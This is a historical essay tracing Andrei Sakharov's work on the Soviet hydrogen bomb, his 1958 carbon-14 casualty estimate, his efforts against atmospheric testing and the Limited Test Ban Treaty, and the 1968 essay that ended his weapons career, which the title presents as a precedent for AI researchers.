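# Andrei Sakharov's path from hydrogen bomb designer to dissident, and its use as a precedent for AI researchers

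## Sakharov's work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1948–1955

Andrei Sakharov (1921–1989) was a Soviet physicist who helped design his country's hydrogen bomb and later became one of its best-known dissidents. He worked for eighteen years at a secret weapons centre, argued with the leadership over nuclear tests, and lost his post after publishing a political essay in 1968. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 and spent most of the 1980s in internal exile. His career interests people who build advanced AI inside secretive companies or state programmes because he repeatedly had to decide what to do with inside knowledge of a dangerous technology.

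In *Autobiography*, Sakharov (1981) described growing up in a large communal apartment, mostly among relatives, with a father who taught physics and wrote textbooks. He studied physics at Moscow University and graduated in 1942, after the wartime evacuation to Central Asia. He then worked in a munitions factory, where he invented a quick way to test the steel cores of anti-tank bullets. In early 1945 he returned to Moscow as a graduate student of Igor Tamm, who headed the theoretical department at the Lebedev Physical Institute.

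### Recruitment and life at the Installation

In August 1945, on his way to the bakery, Sakharov read in a newspaper that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, and his knees buckled. According to *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, part of an online exhibit by the American Institute of Physics, he turned down invitations to join the Soviet bomb project in 1946 and 1947 because he wanted to stay with Tamm and with fundamental physics. In June 1948 the government assigned Tamm to study whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Tamm's group included Sakharov, who wrote that this time "nobody bothered to ask my consent."

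The work demanded political loyalty, and in the autumn of 1948 a state security general invited Sakharov to join the Communist Party. Sakharov refused. According to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, he told the general that some of the Party's past actions seemed wrong to him, including the mass arrests of innocent people and the brutal campaign against better-off peasants. Saying this could have ruined almost anyone else at the time, but Sakharov went unpunished because the project needed him.

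In March 1950 Sakharov moved to the closed weapons centre at Sarov, an old monastery town about 500 kilometres from Moscow. The centre, which was surrounded by barbed wire, had a series of code names in official papers, including Arzamas-16, but the physicists called it the Installation. He had a very large salary and half of a comfortable cottage for his family, while people in the villages outside lived in extreme poverty. Prisoners had built the plants, the roads and the scientists' housing. Each morning until 1953, he could see long grey lines of prisoners from behind his curtains, marching past with guard dogs.

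Security rules forbade the scientists to discuss their work outside the workplace. According to a recollection in Science for Peace's *More on Sakharov*, they got around this by inventing substitute words. By 1955, two armed KGB officers, officially Sakharov's "secretaries", lived next door to him to protect him and prevent "undesirable contacts".

### The Layer Cake and the Third Idea

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, also uses fusion, in which light nuclei (usually forms of hydrogen) join and release energy. Nuclei repel one another, so fusion needs enormous heat and pressure. The designers planned to use a fission explosion to supply them, but it was difficult to make that explosion set off fusion.

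When Tamm's group started, a team under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich was already working on a design derived from espionage on the American programme. The design eventually proved a dead end. Sakharov doubted it early, and within a few months he had proposed a different one, a fission bomb inside alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. He called it the Layer Cake (*sloika* in Russian). The Soviet Union tested it on 12 August 1953 near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with a yield of 400 kilotons, nearly thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

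Whether the Layer Cake counts as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb depends on the definition. The United States had exploded a much larger thermonuclear device in November 1952, but it was a bulky experimental apparatus, so sakharov.space calls the Layer Cake the world's first hydrogen bomb fit for military use. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) classed it as a big boosted fission bomb and put the real Soviet lag behind the Americans at three years. The classification matters because designers could not enlarge the Layer Cake indefinitely.

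The Third Idea, which Soviet physicists arrived at in the spring of 1954, removed the limit on yield. It uses radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate fusion stage, a principle the Americans had reached in 1951. The Soviet team tested it on 22 November 1955. The bomb was designed to yield about three megatons (a megaton is a thousand kilotons), but the team roughly halved this for the test, and it yielded 1.6 megatons.

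Sakharov conceived the Layer Cake, and Vitaly Ginzburg, another of Tamm's students, made one important addition by proposing a better fusion fuel. Sakharov stated both contributions plainly in his memoirs, but he was much vaguer about the Third Idea. He wrote that several people in the two theoretical departments, including him, had apparently thought of it at the same time. He described his part in getting it accepted and built as "perhaps a decisive one", but added that Zeldovich, Yuri Trutnev and others had also played a very great role.

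That vagueness has produced a small historical dispute, which Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* lays out. In 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed Moscow a report that mentioned compression by radiation. German Goncharov, a veteran of Sakharov's group, believed that his colleagues went back to this report in 1954. Thomas Reed, an American weapons veteran, suspected a second, undiscovered leak. The article, written by a biographer of Sakharov, suggests that Sakharov worked out the principle alone and took it to Zeldovich, who recognised it from the Fuchs report. In this account, Zeldovich then supplied details without naming their source, because Sakharov wasn't cleared to see the report, and Sakharov was left thinking that his colleagues had been close to the same discovery. No document survives from the crucial months to support any of the three accounts. The title "father of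 the Soviet hydrogen bomb" is fair for the 1953 design but fits the 1955 design less well.

### Why he worked willingly

Nobody had asked Sakharov whether he wanted to work on the bomb. In memoir passages reprinted in AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he wrote that he had no real choice about taking part, but that "the concentration, the total absorption, and the energy" were his own. The physics was superb, and he admitted that it attracted him, but he said it was not his main reason, since he could have found another problem to amuse him. His main reason was "the inner certainty that this work was indispensable."

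Sakharov's certainty rested on an argument about parity. The United States had atomic bombs and was working towards hydrogen bombs. If it alone had them, it could threaten or attack without fear of retaliation, but if both countries had them, neither could start a war and expect to survive. On this view, a Soviet designer was helping to prevent a third world war. Many of his colleagues thought the same. In a 1990 *Nature* essay excerpted by Science for Peace, the physicist E. L. Feinberg recalled that Lev Landau, whom Stalin had jailed, said repeatedly in the 1960s, "Good for physicists — they saved the world from war."

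Memory of the last war made the argument persuasive. Sakharov had not fought in it, but he wrote that he felt like a soldier in the scientific war that followed. Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, made the same comparison in earnest. AIP's *The Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Sakharov conceding at the same time that he could not ignore "how horrible and inhuman our work was." He also knew that the country was enduring hunger and prison labour for the project, and by his own account this made him work harder so that the sacrifices would not be wasted.

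Sakharov did not think American restraint could have stopped the race. He argued in his memoirs that the Soviet leaders of the day would have seen an American decision to forgo the hydrogen bomb as either a trick or stupidity, and would have pressed ahead in both cases.

Sakharov later became less sure of the parity argument. He wrote that there had been no third world war in forty years and that the balance of terror may have helped, "but I am not at all sure of this"; at the time "the question didn't even arise." He had come to worry about how unstable the balance was and how much the arms race wasted. He also criticized his younger self. When Stalin died in March 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife that he was thinking of the dead man's humanity, though he already knew about the arrests, the torture and the deliberate starvation. The sentence soon made him blush. He explained that he had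 put so much of himself into the cause that he needed to create "an illusory world" to justify it.

Sakharov compared himself with Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the American hydrogen bomb. He wrote that his own position in the 1940s and 1950s was "practically a mirror image" of Teller's, with the countries and slogans exchanged. The one difference he saw was that Teller had opposed the prevailing view and risked ostracism by his colleagues, while Sakharov had done neither.

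In *Patriotic Work*, a review of the memoirs, the molecular biologist Max Perutz found Sakharov's defence of his weapons work inadequate. He wrote that Sakharov the inventor and Sakharov the campaigner "hardly seem to have communicated with each other", and complained that the campaigner never asked whether it had been wise to give such weapons to men like Khrushchev and Brezhnev. This is a little unfair, since Sakharov confessed to building an illusory world, but Perutz did identify the main weakness in the parity argument, which treats the Soviet and American governments as interchangeable. Sakharov eventually compared the Soviet state to a cancer cell, and if he was right, the case for arming it needs more defence than he gave. Feinberg, who knew Sakharov, insisted that he never regarded the bomb as a sin to repent of.

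Nearly all the evidence about Sakharov's motives comes from what he wrote in the 1980s. The Luxembourg Forum gives a date of 1955 for a passage in which he hopes that thermonuclear weapons will deter war and never be used, but the wording is so close to that of his memoirs that the date looks doubtful. Edward Geist, who had examined the published documents of the Soviet project, wrote in a comment on an essay by the historian Alex Wellerstein that the memoirs are not always reliable. However, Sakharov's refusal to join the Party in 1948 suggests that he did not accept Soviet ideology uncritically at the time.

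### The test of November 1955

Sakharov had already seen some of the weapon's effects at the 1953 test. Late in the preparations, the designers realised that fallout would drift well beyond the site, and the authorities had to move thousands of people. After the test, Sakharov drove to the centre of the explosion, where the fused earth crunched underfoot. He also saw a scorched, blinded eagle, which an officer killed to end its suffering.

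The 1955 test went wrong twice. *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014) bases its account largely on Sakharov's memoirs. The first time, on 20 November, clouds covered the target after the bomber had taken off, and the crew had to return with a live hydrogen bomb to an airfield that had iced over. Kurchatov drove out to inspect the runway, and Sakharov assured him that even a crash would probably not cause a nuclear explosion. Soldiers cleared the ice, and the plane landed safely. Kurchatov said he would retire if there was another test like that.

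Two days later the sky was clear, but the air was warmer high up than near the ground. The meteorologists let the test proceed, and nobody had allowed for how the warmer air would affect the shock wave. A shock wave travels faster through warm air, so in these conditions it bends back towards the earth and hits distant places with much more force than usual.

Sakharov had asked to ride in the bomber but was refused, so he watched from a platform outside a laboratory tens of miles away. He stood with his back to the blast and turned when the flash lit the horizon. Despite the freezing weather, he felt heat on his face like that from an open furnace. Minutes later he saw the shock wave approaching, flattening the grass, and shouted to everyone to jump. Only his bodyguard stayed at his post, and only he was knocked down. Zeldovich ran up shouting that it had worked and hugged Sakharov.

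Then the accident reports came in. A trench 36 kilometres from the explosion had collapsed on a group of soldiers, killing one who was in his first year of service. A two-year-old girl died 55 kilometres from the explosion. Wellerstein writes that she was playing with blocks in a primitive shelter after the adults had gone out to look at the cloud; according to sakharov.space, the ceiling of her home fell on her. In another village, the ceiling of a hospital ward fell and badly hurt many patients. The blast injured several dozen people in all. It also broke windows at a meat-packing plant a hundred miles away, scattering glass into the ground beef.

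Sakharov wrote that with more experience the team would have postponed the test, and that casualties might have been avoided if the bomb had gone off on the 20th as planned. He did not hold himself personally responsible for the two deaths, but he "could not escape a feeling of complicity." Above all, he feared that the new force could slip out of control.

That evening the scientists and officers held a banquet, and Sakharov gave the first toast. He hoped that all their devices would explode "as successfully as today's, but always over test sites and never over cities." Everyone fell silent. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the tests, gave a crooked grin and told a parable. An old man wearing only a shirt prays before an icon, "Guide me, harden me." His wife calls from the stove, telling him to pray only to be hard, because she can do the guiding herself. Nedelin proposed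 that they drink to getting hard.

Nedelin's joke made Sakharov feel as if someone had lashed him with a whip. He understood it as Nedelin meant it. The scientists had made the most terrible weapon in history, but its use "would lie entirely outside our control" because the leaders of the Party and the army would make the decisions. Sakharov wrote that he had already known this in the abstract, but now he felt it with his whole being, and the ideas of that moment "completely altered my thinking."

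Wellerstein, like Sakharov, treats the evening as a turning point. It changed Sakharov's thinking more visibly than his conduct, since he went on designing bombs for more than a decade, including the fifty-megaton device of 1961. Feinberg doubted that it changed even his thinking, and was sure that Sakharov's politics would have taken the same course if he had never worked on the bomb.

### Standing and access

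The toast did him no harm, and in September 1956 the state made him a Hero of Socialist Labour for the second time, for the same test. He had received the first award in January 1954, after the Layer Cake, along with a Stalin Prize, a large sum of money, a car and a country house. In October 1953, at 32, he had become the youngest full member of the Academy of Sciences, skipping the usual junior rank, but the public did not know his name. The historian Paul Josephson recounts in Engelsberg Ideas' *Sakharov and Oppenheimer* that his work was so secret that the academicians had to read his file under KGB supervision before they voted.

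Sakharov was influential within the Soviet state. Planners based the size of its first intercontinental missile on his 1953 report about the weight of a future warhead, and a rocket from that programme launched the first satellite in 1957.

He had also begun to sign protests before the banquet. In December 1952 he was the most junior of eleven physicists who wrote to Lavrenty Beria, the security chief in charge of the atomic project, to head off an ideological campaign against relativity and quantum theory. They argued that atomic technology depended on both. The campaign did not go ahead. In October 1955, a month before the test, he joined 296 other scientists in a letter to the Party leadership against Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose political backing had crippled Soviet genetics. Khrushchev was furious but punished no one.

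Sakharov could put his views directly to the country's leaders. At a Kremlin banquet in 1962, he sat between Khrushchev and Brezhnev while they thanked him for his patriotic work. But he was not a Party member and had no administrative duties, so he was not subject to Party discipline. He later wrote that his position let him see a great deal and observe the whole system while remaining "something of an outsider."

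## His campaign against nuclear tests, 1957–1963

Starting with a calculation in 1957, Sakharov used his standing to oppose atmospheric hydrogen bomb tests, the part of his work that had come to trouble him most.

### The carbon-14 calculation

In the late 1950s Teller was promoting a "clean" bomb, which would get nearly all its energy from fusion and leave little of the radioactive debris that fission produces. The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii pointed out in December 1957 that such a bomb would still release huge numbers of neutrons. These turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon with a half-life of about 5,700 years. Sakharov estimated the harm to human health in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, which the Soviet journal *Atomic Energy* published in June 1958 and *Science & Global Security* reprinted in English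 in 1990.

Living things take up carbon-14 along with ordinary carbon, so it enters human tissue and irradiates it from inside. Sakharov estimated the dose from a nuclear explosion by comparison with the carbon-14 that cosmic rays produce. Physicists knew the rate at which cosmic rays produce it and had measured how radioactive it makes a gram of carbon in living things. From those two figures he calculated that the carbon-14 from a one-megaton explosion would deliver a total of 0.00075 roentgens (an old unit of radiation exposure) over the thousands of years it takes to decay. Any one person would receive only a small fraction of that. By his figures, a person receives about ten roentgens from natural sources in a lifetime.

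Sakharov needed the no-threshold assumption to estimate the number of victims from such a small dose. It holds that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of harm. His reason was that a single ionisation, the knocking of an electron out of an atom, can alter a gene, so a weaker dose makes a mutation less likely but never impossible. If harm is proportional to dose, one can multiply the dose by the number of people and ignore how it is spread among them or over the centuries.

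He then needed a risk per roentgen. About 2 per cent of births involved a hereditary disease, and geneticists blamed natural radiation for about 5 per cent of mutations. Dividing by the ten roentgens of a lifetime gave one extra case of hereditary disease per 10,000 people for each roentgen. Sakharov assumed a future world population of 30 billion, so for one megaton the sum is:

30 billion people × 0.00075 roentgens × 1/10,000 ≈ 2,200 hereditary cases

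He tripled this to allow for cancer, weakened immunity and premature ageing, which gave 6,600 victims. Radioactive strontium and caesium from fission added about half as many again, for a total of roughly 10,000 victims per megaton. He assumed that tests up to then had released 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 victims, and he thought the true figure might already be close to a million.

The American physicist Frank von Hippel checked these assumptions in an appendix to the 1990 reprint. He checked them again with newer data in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022). The table gives the main differences, with risks per sievert, a modern unit equal to roughly 100 roentgens.

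| Assumption | Sakharov, 1958 | Later figure given by von Hippel | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of all tests so far | 50 megatons | about 95 megatons | raises it |
| Carbon-14 dose per megaton | 0.00075 roentgens | about 0.0005 | lowers it |
| Future population | 30 billion | 10 billion | lowers it |
| Cancer risk per sievert | 1–2% | 5–20% | raises it |
| Hereditary risk per sievert | 1% | 0.3–0.47%, first generation only | lowers it |

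All countries eventually exploded a total of about 440 megatons in the atmosphere. For that amount, Sakharov's method gives about 3 million victims of carbon-14, and von Hippel's newer figures give between 1.3 and 5.2 million. The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov's errors nearly cancel out. He based his estimate on hereditary disease, but researchers have not demonstrated hereditary damage from radiation in studies of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. Researchers now expect most of the harm to come from cancer, which he underestimated. He also left out the burning of fossil fuels, which dilutes carbon-14 with old carbon that contains none.

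The no-threshold assumption matters more than any of these numbers. A wrong population figure changes the total by a factor of three, but if very small doses were harmless, almost all of the total would disappear. The assumption is still standard, though scientists still debate the effects of low doses. Counting cases can't settle the debate because, as von Hippel acknowledges, a few million extra illnesses over thousands of years will never be detectable among all the others. The total also mixes illnesses with deaths. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that each megaton killed 10,000 people, but about half of radiation-induced cancers are fatal, and better treatment could lower that share.

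Teller drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. In a book published in 1958, he estimated that test fallout shortened the average life by about two days, a thousandth of the loss from smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. This is compatible with Sakharov's arithmetic, since a tiny risk to each of billions of people can add up to a great many victims. They disagreed about whether the total should count. Sakharov considered the objection that new technology always kills some people, as cars do. He replied that cars make life better and kill only when somebody is careless, and that the careless driver is legally responsible. The harm from a test is inevitable once the bomb explodes. Nobody could be punished for it, because nobody could prove which deaths it had caused. Future generations also had no defence against it.

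### Criticism that suited the state

Publishing the paper took little defiance. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Kurchatov had asked Sakharov in 1957 for an article denouncing the American clean bomb. On 31 March 1958 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did the same, but the United States and Britain went ahead with their planned tests. An article by a Soviet scientist on the dangers of testing was now useful to the Soviet government. Khrushchev personally approved a popular version, which came out in several languages in a propaganda magazine for foreign readers. People in the Soviet Union could not get it, according to sakharov.space.

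Neither article attracted notice in the West, where Sakharov was unknown. A few months later the American chemist Linus Pauling published similar estimates in *Science*, and he went on to receive the Nobel Peace Prize for his public campaign against testing.

Sakharov nonetheless went further than his assignment required. He counted the victims of all tests, including the Soviet ones he had helped prepare, and wrote that further testing was incompatible with both humanity and international law. Officials could accept this only during the six months when the Soviet Union was not testing.

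### Kurchatov's trip to Yalta

When the Americans and British carried on, Khrushchev ordered his own scientists to prepare new tests. Sakharov thought this wrong, and also foolish, since a country that reversed itself so quickly would lose all trust in the negotiations. In September 1958 he took five proposals to Kurchatov, whom he considered the only person with any chance of influencing Khrushchev. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduced the page of his memoirs that lists them:

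1. Wait at least a year from Khrushchev's March announcement before testing.
2. Redesign the devices awaiting tests so that the military could deploy them untested.
3. Drop the rule that it could adopt no device without a test.
4. Invest heavily in computers, so that calculation could replace many tests.
5. Develop experiments that imitate parts of an explosion.

Sakharov made these proposals as a weapons designer who accepted that the Soviet Union needed reliable bombs, and he offered another way of getting them. After the United States stopped testing, its weapons laboratories relied on much the same combination of computing and partial experiments.

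The two men talked for about an hour on a bench outside Kurchatov's cottage. Kurchatov, who was ill, broadly agreed, and said he would fly to see Khrushchev in the Crimea if his doctors let him. He went to Yalta, but Khrushchev refused. Sakharov never learned exactly what was said, but he heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and that Kurchatov, who had far more authority than Sakharov, never regained his trust.

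The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September. By November all three nuclear powers had finished their planned series, and they stopped testing while their diplomats negotiated.

### The clash with Khrushchev, July 1961

The pause lasted almost three years. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them, without asking for their opinion, that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans improve their weapons, and asking whether resuming would do irreparable harm to the test-ban talks and disarmament. According to the American Institute of Physics, nobody else at the meeting openly objected.

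Khrushchev answered at the dinner afterwards, in front of Sakharov's colleagues. He spoke for at least half an hour, calmly at first, then red in the face and shouting. He said Sakharov had moved beyond science into politics, where he did not belong, and that scientists should make and test their bombs and leave policy to the specialists. He said he would be "a jellyfish and not Chairman of the Council of Ministers" if he listened to such people. Nedelin had told Sakharov much the same thing in 1955, more briefly and less crudely.

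Khrushchev had reasons for testing that the note did not address. According to Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), he was in the middle of a crisis over Berlin, had hardly any missiles that could reach the United States, and badly wanted to look tough to the new president, John F. Kennedy. In September he defended the tests to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, as a response to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). He did not punish Sakharov and later called him "a moral crystal among scientists."

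### The fifty-megaton bomb

Sakharov then went back to the Installation, where he led the team that designed and built a bomb of about 100 megatons in four months. A few days before the test, he was still altering the design because a colleague had predicted that it would fail. A bomber dropped the bomb over the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961, producing the most powerful explosion in history.

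The bomb exploded at about half its possible power because Sakharov had replaced the uranium in its final stage with lead. Only about 3 per cent of its energy came from fission, which made it one of the cleanest bombs ever tested in proportion to its yield. But Sakharov had shown in 1958 that fusion bombs also produce harmful carbon-14. By his estimate of 6,600 victims per megaton, the carbon-14 from fifty megatons would eventually harm 330,000 people.

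It is hard to tell how reluctantly Sakharov did this. sakharov.space describes a man forced to obey an order he disagreed with, but Wellerstein, drawing on the memoirs, writes that Sakharov had been thinking about such a bomb well before anybody formally requested it. Sakharov had come to see the bomb as a way to help end the tests. He hoped that if the series went far enough and set "an absolute record", the leadership would never ask for another atmospheric series. But the Soviet Union was testing again the following September.

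Sakharov kept thinking like a designer after the explosion. Since enemy fighters could easily shoot down a bomber, he imagined a submarine launching the big bomb at ports inside a giant torpedo. He described the idea to Rear Admiral Fomin, who said that sailors fought armed opponents in open battle and found such mass killing repugnant. Sakharov was ashamed and never raised it again. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* notes that a giant nuclear torpedo had been a Soviet project as early as 1952, with Stalin's approval, so the story is better evidence of Sakharov's conscience than of the weapon's history.

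### The duplicate test of September 1962

By 1962 the Soviet Union had two rival weapons centres, the Installation and the newer Chelyabinsk-70 in the Urals. Each had designed a warhead of the same power and wanted to test it. Sakharov thought one test was enough, because a second would double the number of victims and teach the designers almost nothing. He had come to see atmospheric testing as "no different from secretly pouring disease-producing microbes into a city's water supply", a view his colleagues did not share.

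Sakharov first asked Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the nuclear weapons industry, to cancel one of the tests, and Slavsky refused. He then went to Yevgeny Zababakhin, who headed the rival centre, Chelyabinsk-70, and offered to give up the Installation's own test. Chelyabinsk-70 tested its device on 25 September. The device worked but was somewhat heavier than the Installation's, so the Installation's test stayed on the schedule. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, without success. Slavsky, irritated by the interference, secretly moved the explosion several hours earlier so that Sakharov could not stop it.

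The test took place on 27 September and was a triumph for Sakharov's own centre. He put his face down on his desk and wept. He said the most terrible lesson of his life was that "you can't sit on two chairs at once", and he resolved to devote himself to ending tests that harmed living things.

This defeat hurt more than the one in 1961, though far less was at stake. In 1961 Khrushchev could claim to know things about foreign policy that a physicist did not. The American Institute of Physics observes that the dispute of 1962 was domestic and technical, and Sakharov knew as much about it as anybody in the country. He had the better argument, could appeal directly to the head of government, and was willing to sacrifice his own centre's interests, but the rivalry between two laboratories and one minister's impatience were enough to defeat him.

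### His part in the Limited Test Ban Treaty

Diplomats had been trying since October 1958 to agree on a ban on all tests, and underground explosions were the main obstacle. Instruments could detect a test in the air from far away, but a small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet territory. By early 1963 they thought eight to ten inspections a year were enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five. Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would be spies, offered two or three.

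That spring Viktor Adamskii, a physicist who worked under Sakharov, suggested leaving underground tests out of the treaty. A ban on tests in the air, in space and under water would need no inspectors, and it would end nearly all the radioactive contamination. Adamskii set out the idea in a memorandum to Khrushchev. He recalled in *Dear Mr. Krushchev* that worry about fallout had led him and his colleagues to lobby the leadership. Sakharov supported him enthusiastically and took the proposal to Slavsky, suggesting that the Soviet Union make the offer itself. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed such a treaty to the Americans. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, and the three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

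The idea was originally American. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) records that the United States had raised a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and that Khrushchev rejected it out of hand until late spring 1963. Sakharov and Adamskii revived an offer their own government had turned down. Any effect Sakharov had was therefore on Khrushchev's change of mind, and historians disagree about how large it was.

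The American Institute of Physics gives him the most credit, writing that he "finally succeeded in convincing" the leadership to accept the American proposal. Von Hippel writes that the leadership listened this time, but he also credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and worldwide protests over fallout. His earlier article, *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017), gave only the sobering effect of the crisis as the reason for the ban. Burr and Montford attribute the change to the crisis, the deadlock over inspections, secret messages between the leaders and Kennedy's conciliatory speech of June 1963. They add that the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, which was determined to test.

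Burr and Montford worked from American documents, which are unlikely to record a conversation in a Soviet ministry. The claims for Sakharov's influence have a weakness too, since they rest largely on what he and Adamskii later wrote. The dates fit, because the lobbying took place in the same spring that Khrushchev changed his position. But Sakharov had argued against testing in 1958, 1961 and 1962, with equal conviction and through equally powerful people, and had failed each time. In 1963 Khrushchev had several other reasons to want what Sakharov was recommending. Most likely, Sakharov and Adamskii brought the leadership a workable proposal when it was looking for one, and the treaty would probably have come without them, perhaps somewhat later.

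Sakharov was proud of his part in the treaty and believed that it had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions. The United States and the Soviet Union had exploded 264 megatons in 1961 and 1962, and on his own assumptions another year at that pace would have added more than 800,000 victims of carbon-14. The treaty did less to slow the arms race. Underground testing became routine, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

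The success also gave him a reason to stay at the Installation. He began to work seriously on pure science again that autumn but kept his weapons post for another five years, partly because he believed his presence there might "at some crisis point be decisively important."

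## The 1968 essay, exile in Gorky and return

In 1967 Sakharov again tried to use his position to change policy. He wrote a secret memorandum advising the Soviet leadership to accept a US proposal for a moratorium on defences against ballistic missiles. According to AIP's *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*, he argued that missile defences would undermine mutual assured destruction, the balance of terror he had helped to create. If one country could shoot down missiles, its rival would build more of them to get through. In *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* (1999), his widow, Elena Bonner, added that he would have allowed a small system able to stop one or several missiles from an outlaw regime.

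He also prepared an article on the subject and asked to publish it in the open press. He hoped it would help Western scientists to "curb their 'hawks'", as he thought they had done before the test ban treaty. The leadership told him the article was "unsuitable for publication." In his earlier protests he had asked officials to change a decision, but this time he was asking them to allow public discussion of one, and their refusal left him no permitted way to start it.

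His standing was already slipping. In February 1967 he had written to Brezhnev in defence of four young people arrested over samizdat, uncensored texts that readers copied and passed on. According to sakharov.space's *The Turning Point*, his minister, Slavsky, responded by telling a meeting of physicists that Sakharov was a good scientist but "muddleheaded" as a politician. Sakharov lost one of his posts and about half his salary, though he remained deputy scientific director of the Installation. When he telephoned Brezhnev about a factory that threatened to pollute Lake Baikal, Brezhnev avoided the subject, and the two never spoke again.

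### The argument of the essay

Early in 1968 a friend suggested that Sakharov write about the role of intellectuals in the modern world. He wrote openly at the Installation from seven in the evening until midnight. According to the Andrei Sakharov Foundation's *Fifty-seven years ago* (2025), his office secretary typed the manuscript. In *Sakharov: Years in Exile*, memoir extracts that *Time* magazine published, Sakharov said he felt compelled to speak partly because he had helped build the bomb and the work had given him "special knowledge" of thermonuclear warfare. The Prague Spring, in which Czechoslovakia's Communist leaders were abolishing censorship, also encouraged him.

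Sakharov opened *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom* by complaining that nobody yet used a scientific method to direct policy, the economy or military affairs. He meant a method based on deep analysis of facts and views, "presupposing unprejudiced, unfearing open discussions." He then put forward two theses, that the division of mankind threatens it with destruction and that human society cannot do without intellectual freedom. The Council of Europe's *Andrei Sakharov and human rights* (2010) reprints both theses with other long passages of the essay.

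His list of dangers began with nuclear war. Thermonuclear missiles were enormously destructive, fairly cheap and hard to defend against, and he repeated his call for a moratorium on missile defences. He went on to famine, overpopulation, racism, police dictatorships and the numbing effect of mass culture. The pages on pollution are among the most far-sighted. He warned that carbon dioxide from burning coal was changing the atmosphere and would reach a dangerous level sooner or later. He also calculated that waste growing by 10 per cent a year would multiply twenty thousand times in a century. (The exact figure is nearer fourteen thousand.)

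Sakharov gave several reasons why a society without free discussion could not see or correct such dangers. The problems were complicated and connected, so nobody could work out the consequences of a policy without hearing objections to it. Officials also had interests of their own. He blamed the damage to Lake Baikal on bureaucratic prestige, and asked who would guarantee that Party officials always served the working class "rather than their own caste interests". People who heard only one version of events were also vulnerable to what he called mass myths, which demagogues could use to build a dictatorship.

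Stalinism was his main example. He estimated that at least ten to fifteen million people had died under it from torture, execution and the camps. Of more than 1.2 million Party members arrested between 1936 and 1939, he wrote, only fifty thousand regained their freedom. Unlike Hitler, who had announced his cruelty openly, Stalin had hidden his behind a progressive socialist ideology, which made it harder for decent people to recognise. The Soviet Union still had not published the archives, so it could not learn from what had happened.

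Sakharov called freedom of thought "the only guarantee" against such myths. That claim is too strong, because Germany had a largely free press while Hitler was rising. Sakharov's examples support the weaker claim that a society that forbids criticism will discover its mistakes late and find it hard to admit them.

Sakharov proposed convergence to end the division of mankind. The capitalist and socialist systems would each adopt the best of the other until both were democratic, pluralist societies with scientific government and could work together on hunger, disarmament and the environment. He excluded fascist, racist, militarist and Maoist ideologies, which rejected compromise. As immediate steps, he asked the Soviet leadership for a law to end arbitrary censorship, an amnesty for political prisoners, a full exposure of Stalin's crimes, wider economic reform and a law on environmental protection.

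Slavsky attacked convergence when he summoned Sakharov to the ministry that July. Sakharov recalled the minister telling him that nobody could make capitalism humane and that only Soviet strength would keep the peace. Slavsky also said that Sakharov had no moral right to condemn Stalin's generation, because he had benefited from its sacrifices and had himself helped to break the American atomic monopoly. The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn objected from the opposite direction, predicting in Time's *Solzhenitsyn Resumes the Dialogue* that two societies with separate vices would merge into one that was "doubly immoral". Sakharov later conceded that his vision was somewhat utopian, and said in 1973 that he had written the essay as a privileged man, isolated from ordinary people.

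### From samizdat to the Western press

On 1 April 1968 Sakharov took a typed copy of the essay to Moscow and gave it to the historian Roy Medvedev, who planned to make a dozen or more carbon copies. Medvedev warned him that some might end up abroad, and Sakharov replied that he had taken that into account. They held this conversation in writing, in case anyone was listening.

In May Sakharov told Yuli Khariton, the scientific director of the Installation, that he was giving the essay to samizdat. "For God's sake, don't do that," Khariton said. By June the KGB was finding copies everywhere, and its chairman, Yuri Andropov, sent Khariton to ask Sakharov to withdraw it. Khariton read it overnight in his private railway carriage and told Sakharov the content was awful. Sakharov answered that the essay expressed his beliefs and that it was too late to withdraw it.

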